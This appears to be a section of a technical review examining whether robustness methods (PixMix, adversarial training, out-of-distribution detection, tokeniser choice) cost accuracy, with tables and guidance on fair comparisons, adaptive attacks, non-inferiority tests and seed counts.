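In *PixMix*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) looked for one change that improves many measures at once. Their method mixes each training photo up to four times with another picture, by adding or multiplying their pixel values, and keeps the photo's original label. The other picture is either a freshly altered copy of the photo or one of about 19,000 fractals and feature visualisations, which are patterns that strongly activate particular units in a network. The fractals and visualisations are meant to add complex structure, which random noise lacks.

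The next table gives the results on CIFAR-100. The attack is 20-step PGD with a small budget of 2/255. Calibration error is the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, measured here on corrupted photos.

| Training | Accuracy | Error on corrupted photos | Accuracy under attack | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic augmentation | 78.7% | 50.0% | 3.2% | 31.2% | 77.7% |
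| Cutout (blanks out part of each photo) | 80.1% | 51.5% | 1.5% | 31.1% | 74.3% |
| Mixup | 78.9% | 48.0% | 2.6% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| CutMix (pastes in part of another photo) | 79.7% | 51.5% | 3.0% | 29.3% | 74.4% |
| AutoAugment | 80.4% | 47.0% | 1.9% | 24.9% | 80.4% |
| AugMix | 79.4% | 35.4% | 4.4% | 18.8% | 84.9% |
| PixMix | 79.7% | 30.5% | 7.1% | 8.1% | 89.3% |

Mixup, a typical competing method, improved calibration a lot and corruption error a little, but made detection worse. Outlier exposure, which is not in the table, had the highest AUROC, at 90.3%, but lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

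PixMix improved every measure on all three datasets in the study. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as the first method to do so and write that each of the others fell below the baseline somewhere. But their full results show that AugMix also beat the baseline on every measure on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, as did AutoAugment on ImageNet. AugMix fell below the baseline only in detection on CIFAR-10, where AUROC dropped from 91.9% to 89.2%.

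The study reports every measure for seven methods on each dataset, so its results also show how often accuracy improves together with each of the other measures. Accuracy and corruption error both improved in 15 of 21 cases, and accuracy and detection in 10 of 21. Accuracy and adversarial accuracy both improved in 4 of 14 cases, all of them AugMix or PixMix. The 14 cases exclude ImageNet, where every network's accuracy under this attack fell to zero.

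The ImageNet results may overstate the methods' benefits. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 for 90 more passes with each method. The baseline's accuracy of 76.1% is almost identical to the original ResNet-50's, so the baseline may not have had those extra passes.

In the 56-network comparison, both versions of PixMix raised accuracy but lowered mean AUROC, to 88.07% after 90 passes and 87.29% after 180. In the original study, PixMix had raised AUROC on ImageNet from 79.7% to 85.7%. The choice of unfamiliar inputs probably explains much of the disagreement, since three of the seven kinds in the original study were artificial noise or blobs. For a classifier of scenes, such as kitchens and beaches, Hendrycks and colleagues report that PixMix raised the average AUROC from 54% to 100% on the three artificial kinds, but only from 72% to 78% on the other four. On photos of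 scenes from new categories, the hardest kind, the AUROC rose from 61.5% to 62.3%.

### Which benchmarks rise with accuracy

Another approach is to compare many existing models and check whether the more accurate ones are also more robust. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this for a wide range of safety benchmarks. They were concerned that a developer could train a more capable model and present its scores as progress on safety.

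For image classifiers, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between ordinary ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photos that classifiers often get wrong. For accuracy under a PGD attack, the correlation was −0.42. Language models showed a similar split. Scores on AdvGLUE, a fixed set of adversarially altered texts, had a correlation of 0.66 with general capability, close to the 0.62 for the unaltered tasks. Resistance to attacks that search for a harmful prompt was negatively correlated with general capability. Ren and colleagues did not study the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

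Ren and colleagues calculated the −0.42 correlation across adversarially trained models, and 52 of the 64 models in their list are four network designs trained with different budgets. A larger budget usually makes a network more robust and less accurate, so one would expect a negative correlation. The pattern often reverses among the robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, where data and network size also vary.

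Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 networks, a collection later expanded to the 56 networks. Ordinary accuracy had an average correlation of 0.79 with accuracy on all but two kinds of benchmark. It had no significant correlation with accuracy under adversarial attack or on photos repainted in artistic styles.

Their results also show that a simple count can leave out a lot. They attacked each network with a budget of only 0.5/255, an eighth of the budget RobustBench uses for ImageNet. These are some of the networks with adversarial training in the ℓ2 norm.

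| Training budget (ℓ2) | Accuracy | Accuracy under the weak attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.81% | 18.88% |
| 0.03 | 75.77% | 40.05% |
| 0.25 | 74.14% | 61.23% |
| 1 | 70.42% | 64.37% |
| 5 | 56.14% | 53.63% |

All nine non-zero budgets lowered ordinary accuracy, so none improved both measures. But the budget of 0.03 more than doubled accuracy under attack and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.04 points, or 20 photos out of 50,000. Most users would consider that loss negligible if they expected only very weak attacks.

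### The counts together

The units differ from row to row (models, methods or tasks), so the rows can't be added up.

| Robustness measure | Changes tried | Joint improvements | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial accuracy, usual budgets | 184 robust models | 2 | Standard model of the same or a related design |
| Adversarial accuracy, budget 0.5/255 | 9 training budgets | 0 | Same training without attacks |
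| Adversarial accuracy, budget 2/255 | 7 methods on 2 datasets | 4 of 14 | Basic augmentation |
| Accuracy on corrupted photos | 7 methods on 3 datasets | 15 of 21 | Basic augmentation |
| Detection, 7 kinds of unfamiliar input | 7 methods on 3 datasets | 10 of 21 | Basic augmentation |
| Detection, mean of 21 detectors | 55 training recipes | 2 | Original ResNet-50 |
| Detection, near and far outliers | 14 methods designed for detection | 1, on 2 of 4 benchmarks | Ordinary training with the softmax score |
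| Odd splits of text, in worked examples | 1 method on 7 tasks | 3 of 7 | Normally split examples |
| Odd splits of text, from the start of training | 1 method on 4 benchmarks | 0 of 4 | Normal splits |

A single change rarely improves both standard and adversarial accuracy. Bunzel reports the two cases in the first row, each with a margin of about 0.4 points over a doubtful baseline. The four cases in the third row are real gains over the baseline, but the networks remain far from robust. Even the best network, trained with PixMix on CIFAR-10, misclassified 82% of the attacked photos.

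Joint improvement is common for natural changes in the input. More data and pretraining often produce it, and the fourth row suggests that better augmentation is often enough. That row covers only artificial corruptions such as blur and fog, but the rate could differ for a change of hospital or camera. The study of 204 ImageNet models gives no comparable count because it measures effective robustness, which requires more robustness than the usual line predicts from a model's standard accuracy. A change that moves a model up that line raises both accuracies but adds no effective robustness.

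The detection rows range from 2 in 55 to nearly half, so a single overall rate would not be very useful. The studies use different training recipes, detectors and unfamiliar inputs. AutoAugment has the best record, improving both accuracy and detection on all three datasets in the PixMix study and again in the 56-network comparison. AugMix did the same except on CIFAR-10, where it made detection worse. The two tokenisation rows each test a single method, so they are weak evidence of how often a new way of splitting text would help.

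### Why published successes overstate the rate

Counting joint improvements in the titles and abstracts of papers would give a much higher rate than any in the table, because researchers are more likely to write up a change that worked. Suppose one change in ten improves both measures, and researchers publish 80% of the successes but only 10% of the failures. For every 100 changes, they would publish 8 successes and 9 failures, a success rate of 47%. These percentages are hypothetical, and the real ones are hard to find because unpublished trials leave no record.

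Selection also happens within a paper. In *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele report improving both accuracy and robustness in a vision transformer. They noticed that the network's attention concentrates on a few patches of a photo, and that adding noise can change which ones. Their method blends each patch with its neighbours over a distance set by the network, and penalises the network when different patches attend to the same few. ImageNet accuracy rose from 83.9% to 84.3%, and corruption error fell from 46.1 to 43.7.

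Guo and colleagues also list six ways of doing the blending without the penalty. All six reduced corruption error, but two lowered accuracy, one by 1.2 points. The abstract mentions only the final method, so a survey of abstracts would count one success in one attempt, while the fuller list shows four successes in six. Even that rate may be too high, because the list may not include everything the researchers tried.

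A weak baseline also inflates the rate, because changes that only bring it up to ordinary practice count as successes. This happened with the undertrained detection baseline on TinyImageNet. Sometimes the baseline figure is wrong. In an early version of Bunzel's comparison, one robust ResNet-18 appeared to be 21.08 points more accurate than its standard counterpart, but the gain disappeared when he corrected the standard network's accuracy.

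## What evidence would show that robustness does not cost accuracy

The claim that robustness does not reduce accuracy has three versions, and each requires different evidence. The table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| This change improved both measures | Gains over a stated baseline that are too large to be chance | The gains vanish in a repeat or under a stronger attack |
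| This method costs no accuracy at equal resources | A comparison with a standard model that had the same design, data, compute and tuning, in which any loss of accuracy is smaller than a margin fixed beforehand | A careful comparison in which the loss exceeds the margin |
| No trade-off exists at the frontier | One attainable classifier that no other attainable classifier beats on either measure | A proof that no such classifier exists for the data in question |

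A trade-off between robustness and accuracy can remain no matter how many times new models improve both. If a robust model has 80% accuracy and 50% adversarial accuracy, and twenty successive papers each add half a point to both, the last model has 90% and 60%. A standard model with 96% accuracy is still more accurate. Each joint improvement shows only that the previous model was not on the frontier between accuracy and robustness.

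On CIFAR-10, a single classifier with 99.5% accuracy and 75% adversarial accuracy would be better evidence than many models that each improve both measures, because it would match both the best standard models and the best robust ones. It would not be fully conclusive, since someone might later build a less accurate model with 85% adversarial accuracy. Failing to build such a classifier would not prove that the trade-off is real, either.

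The claim that a method does not reduce accuracy is easier to test, because it concerns only one method and researchers can limit it to particular datasets.

### Giving both networks the same chances

To test whether robustness lowers accuracy, a team trains some networks with the robust method and others without it, using the same architecture and data for all of them, including any generated images and any pretraining. Published results often lack such a matched comparison, and Bunzel had to compare about half of his robust models with networks of a related design.

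Equal compute is harder to define, because adversarial training with seven attack steps needs about eight gradient computations per update and ordinary training needs one. The robust network therefore gets about eight times the compute if both make the same number of passes through the data. Giving the standard network equal compute means eight times as many passes, and it may start to memorise its training photos. A fair solution is to let the standard network use up to the same compute and keep whichever length of training works best on held-out photos.

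Both methods should also get the same number of tuning trials, because the amount of tuning can change which one scores higher. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compared learning algorithms on control tasks and found that the choice of settings caused more variation than the random seed in 92% of cases. In continuous control, the ranking of the algorithms still depended on the amount of tuning even after their scores had begun to level off. These algorithms were not classifiers, but the undertrained baseline on TinyImageNet shows that detection research has had a similar problem.

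Most robust methods also have a setting that trades accuracy for robustness, such as β in TRADES. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends plotting each method across the full range of this setting, so that nobody can pick one flattering point. Suppose a new method has 85% accuracy and 50% adversarial accuracy, and TRADES has 84% and 49%. If a different β gives TRADES 86% and 51%, the new method only appeared better because β was poorly chosen for TRADES.

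### Attacks designed for the defence

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the agreed limits on the attacker. Thermometer encoding looked robust until researchers tested it with an adaptive attack.

Researchers often miss weaknesses in their own defences even when they look for them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. Because no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

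*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) is a later example that also uses a new input representation. It stacks copies of each photo at four resolutions, with random noise, small shifts and colour changes. The network makes predictions from several of its layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines them so that a large error in one layer cannot determine the answer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack without adversarial training, which would have put the network close to the best robust models.

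In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with the released code and attacked it in several ways. From the fourth row on, each row adds a change to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Altered photos made against a copy that averages the layers' predictions instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
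| Each step averaged over many random versions of the photo | 27.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

The tests used only 100 photos, but a 50-point fall is far too large to be due to chance. CrossMax and the randomness had made it hard for the attack to find a useful direction, and the network itself was not very robust.

Attackers also make mistakes. In an earlier version of this evaluation, a bug let the changes grow to ten times the budget. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports changes of up to twenty times the budget. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues now save the altered photos and check them with a separate program. The note also reports that many successful attacks within the budget fool people too. If so, a budget of 8/255 sometimes allows changes to the true class, which no classifier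 should have to resist.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a way to test the attack itself. Testers modify the defended network so that a harmful change certainly exists within the budget, then run the original attack. If the attack misses that change, its failure against the real defence is weak evidence that the defence is robust. The original attack on the multi-resolution defence passed this test only 60% of the time.

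Some defences hold up much better under adaptive attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested several that compress and rebuild each photo before classifying it. The adversarial accuracy of one collapsed, but the defences that rebuilt photos with more realistic detail lost only a little of theirs.

### Test data kept out of tuning

The team should also test several natural changes and several sets of unfamiliar inputs, because a method can help with one and harm another. None of this test data should influence the choice of settings. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) measured the effect of breaking this rule for 12 detectors of unusual graphs (sets of linked points, such as the atoms in a molecule). Using test labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training raised AUROC by 5.66 points on average. The effect may differ for images, but 5.66 points is more than many of the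 gains detection papers report.

To avoid this, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) sets aside photos for tuning, with 1,000 familiar photos for CIFAR, 5,000 for ImageNet, and unfamiliar photos from classes that are not in the final test. The team should also check that the "unfamiliar" classes are unfamiliar to the detector. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traced one detector's poor results to a benchmark that counted a class as unfamiliar even though the detector had been fitted to examples of it.

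The choice of settings can even make a finding disappear. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, one detector spotted red ink marks on skin photos more easily than purple or black ones at most layers of the network, but at some layers there was no difference.

Testing more datasets makes a false gain more likely. If each of five independent tests has a 2.5% chance of showing a false gain, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%. The team should therefore name its main measures in advance and report all the results.

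Those results should include important subgroups, such as patients from each hospital, because an average can hide groups for which the more accurate model does worse. The team also has to count independent cases correctly. Krishnamachari warns against treating a million observations from one run as a million experiments. Similarly, 10,000 photos from five wildlife cameras are closer to five tests of a new location than to 10,000.

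### Extra controls for tokenisers

Tokenisers are harder to compare fairly because models trained on the same number of tokens see different amounts of text. Altıntaş and colleagues still trained their models on the same number of tokens, because using the same amount of text would have meant different numbers of training steps, leaving some models undertrained or overtrained.

The tokeniser also changes the number of weights, since a network stores a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. With 2,048 numbers per token, a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens needs about 524 million weights, while ByT5's 259 tokens need about half a million. A small model's total size can therefore depend heavily on its vocabulary.

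Researchers need to match compute separately. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) trained 1,308 models within fixed compute budgets and gave each model 8,192 bytes of text at a time, so that longer tokens did not let it see more context. No single experiment can match all of text, weights, compute and training steps. A sensible approach is to run one comparison with equal text and another with equal compute, and to trust a result more if it holds in both.

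Subgroup results also matter. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) compared 54 tokenisers using models with the same design and number of training tokens. It measured how well each model predicted text in 31 languages, using bits per byte so that the tokenisers could be compared fairly. For a pair of languages, the better of two tokenisers was the same in both only about 71% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Sixteen tokenisers were the best for at least one language, so a tokeniser with a better average could easily be worse for many users.

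### Testing whether accuracy fell by less than a margin

Researchers often report that a robust method caused "no significant loss" of accuracy, but the test may simply have been too small to detect one. Suppose a robust model and a standard model are tested on the same 1,000 photos. Only the robust model is right on 32 of them, and only the standard model is right on 48. The robust model's accuracy is 1.6 points lower, but the difference is not statistically significant.

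A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new model's accuracy is lower by at least a margin m, and the model passes only if the data rule this out. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends the test when a new model has practical advantages that its accuracy doesn't capture, and robustness can be one of them.

For two models tested on the same n photos, let b be the number that only the new model gets right and c the number that only the old one gets right. The change in accuracy and its standard error are

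d = (b − c)/n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The new model passes if d − 1.96 × SE is above −m.

Suppose n is 10,000 and exactly one of the two models is right on 8% of the photos, with b = 420 and c = 380. The new model gains 0.4 points, with a standard error of about √800/10,000, or 0.28 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from a loss of 0.15 points to a gain of 0.95. This is compatible with no change, but it rules out a loss of half a point, so the new model passes with a margin of 0.5 points and would fail with a margin of 0.1.

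The team has to fix the margin before seeing the results, because the verdict depends on it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a margin of 2 points of accuracy for all its comparisons. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) uses half a point of AUROC, partly because results vary by about that much between random seeds.

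A good margin also depends on how accurate the standard model is. A loss of 2 points would raise the error rate of the best ImageNet model from 9% to 11%, which some users might accept. On CIFAR-10, it would raise the best model's error rate from 0.5% to 2.5%, five times as many mistakes.

A claim that a method improves robustness without reducing accuracy also needs evidence that robustness rose. If the accuracy and robustness tests are independent and each has an 80% chance of succeeding, both will succeed only 64% of the time. A team that wants an 80% chance of passing both needs a larger experiment than either test would require alone.

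### How many images and seeds would settle it

If the true gain is 0.4 points and the models disagree on 8% of photos, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the gain needs about

0.08 × (2.8/0.004)² ≈ 39,000 photos

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 95% interval, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test photos.

Results also vary with the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training photos. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* trained each of its networks 100 times with different seeds. The table gives the standard deviation (SD) of accuracy in percentage points and the number of seeds per method needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.4 points. The number of seeds is 2 × (2.8 × SD/0.4)².

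| Network | CIFAR-10 SD | Seeds needed | CIFAR-100 SD | Seeds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | 5 | 0.44 | 19 |
| ResNet56 | 0.61 | 37 | 1.41 | 195 |
| ResNet110 | 0.17 | 3 | 0.49 | 24 |

These numbers are based on the assumptions that both methods vary equally and that the team already knows by how much, so the smallest ones should be a little higher. Most studies use three to ten seeds, which may be enough for ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 but is far too few for ResNet56.

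Training with more seeds shows whether a gain repeats on one test set, but not whether it would hold on new photos. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.15 percentage points on the test set, but he estimates that it was only 0.033 points on all photos of the same kind, so the networks that scored highest did so mostly by chance on those particular test photos.

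His results let us estimate how much of the 8% disagreement comes from the random seeds. He found that networks trained with different seeds make nearly independent errors, which predicts that accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.145 points. Two networks trained identically except for their seeds would then disagree in correctness on about 2 × 10,000 × 0.00145², or 4.2%, of the photos. If the networks in the example are similar, seeds cause about half of their disagreement. Averaging over very many seeds would remove that half and reduce the standard error from 0.28 to about 0.19 points. A gain of 0.4 points would then be barely significant, so the team would still want more test photos.

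Measuring accuracy on shifted data takes more training seeds than measuring it on ordinary data, because it varies more from run to run. For networks trained on ImageNet, Jordan estimates that accuracy has a standard deviation across seeds of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photos and 0.257 on sketches, after removing the noise from the choice of test images. The number of seeds needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard deviation, so sketches would need about 57 times as many.

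A very narrow confidence interval can leave out variation between training seeds. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) compared two tokenisers on 47,384 documents and found a difference of 0.0031 bits per byte, with a 95% interval from 0.0029 to 0.0032. This interval accounts only for the choice of documents, so the researchers also trained models with other seeds, and the same tokeniser was better on average.

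### Correlations across models

A correlation across existing models can't replace this experiment, because the models differ in many ways at once. Here are four invented networks.

| Network | Adversarial training | Accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Light | 80% | 50% |
| Small | Heavy | 76% | 54% |
| Large | Light | 90% | 64% |
| Large | Heavy | 86% | 68% |

Across the four networks, accuracy and adversarial accuracy have a correlation of 0.79. The correlation is positive because the larger networks do better on both, yet heavier adversarial training lowers accuracy by 4 points at both sizes. The correlation can help someone choose among these four networks, but using it to predict the effect of heavier adversarial training gives the wrong answer. Differences in size can also produce a misleading negative correlation, for instance if the most robust networks happen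 to be small.

The same problem affects comparisons of released language models with different tokenisers. Even in the controlled experiment of Meister and colleagues, 99.4% of the variation in bits per byte came from differences between languages, so we would learn almost nothing about the tokenisers from a correlation that pooled the languages. Some of the 54 tokenisers are also near copies of each other, so Meister and colleagues group these into families instead of treating all 54 as independent evidence.

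### A verdict on an invented paper

Suppose a paper called "Robustness for Free" adversarially trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a new encoding that rounds parts of each photo to codes. Compared with the same training without the encoding, accuracy on the 10,000 unaltered test photos rises from 84.0% to 84.4%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 48% to 57%. On 8% of the unaltered photos, one network is right and the other is wrong. "Robustness for Free" concludes that robustness does not reduce accuracy.

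| Check | What the authors did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same architecture and data | Used a ResNet-18 and the same photos for both methods | Pass |
| Same compute | Gave both methods the same total | Pass |
| Same tuning effort | Tried 40 settings for the new method and one for the baseline | Fail |
| Whole curve | Trained both methods with five different budgets | Pass |
| Adaptive attack | Used only AutoAttack | Fail |
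| Natural changes and unfamiliar inputs | Tested several sets of each, none of them used for tuning | Pass |
| Subgroups | Reported every class separately | Pass |
| Seeds | Used one per method | Fail |
| Margin fixed beforehand | Set none | Fail |
| Standard model for comparison | Compared only with adversarial training | Fail |

The accuracy gain is the same 0.4 points as in the earlier calculation, so it could be due to chance. The 9-point gain in adversarial accuracy is too large to be chance, but the rounding may have stopped AutoAttack from finding changes that cause errors. If an adaptive attack lowers the new model's adversarial accuracy to 46%, below the baseline's 48%, the new model has not improved on both measures.

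If the new model kept 55% accuracy under a good adaptive attack, and both gains held with many more seeds, a larger test set and a properly tuned baseline, the results would show a joint improvement over adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The paper's title would still be wrong, because a standard ResNet-18 has 93.02% accuracy in Bunzel's list, 8.6 points more than the new model.
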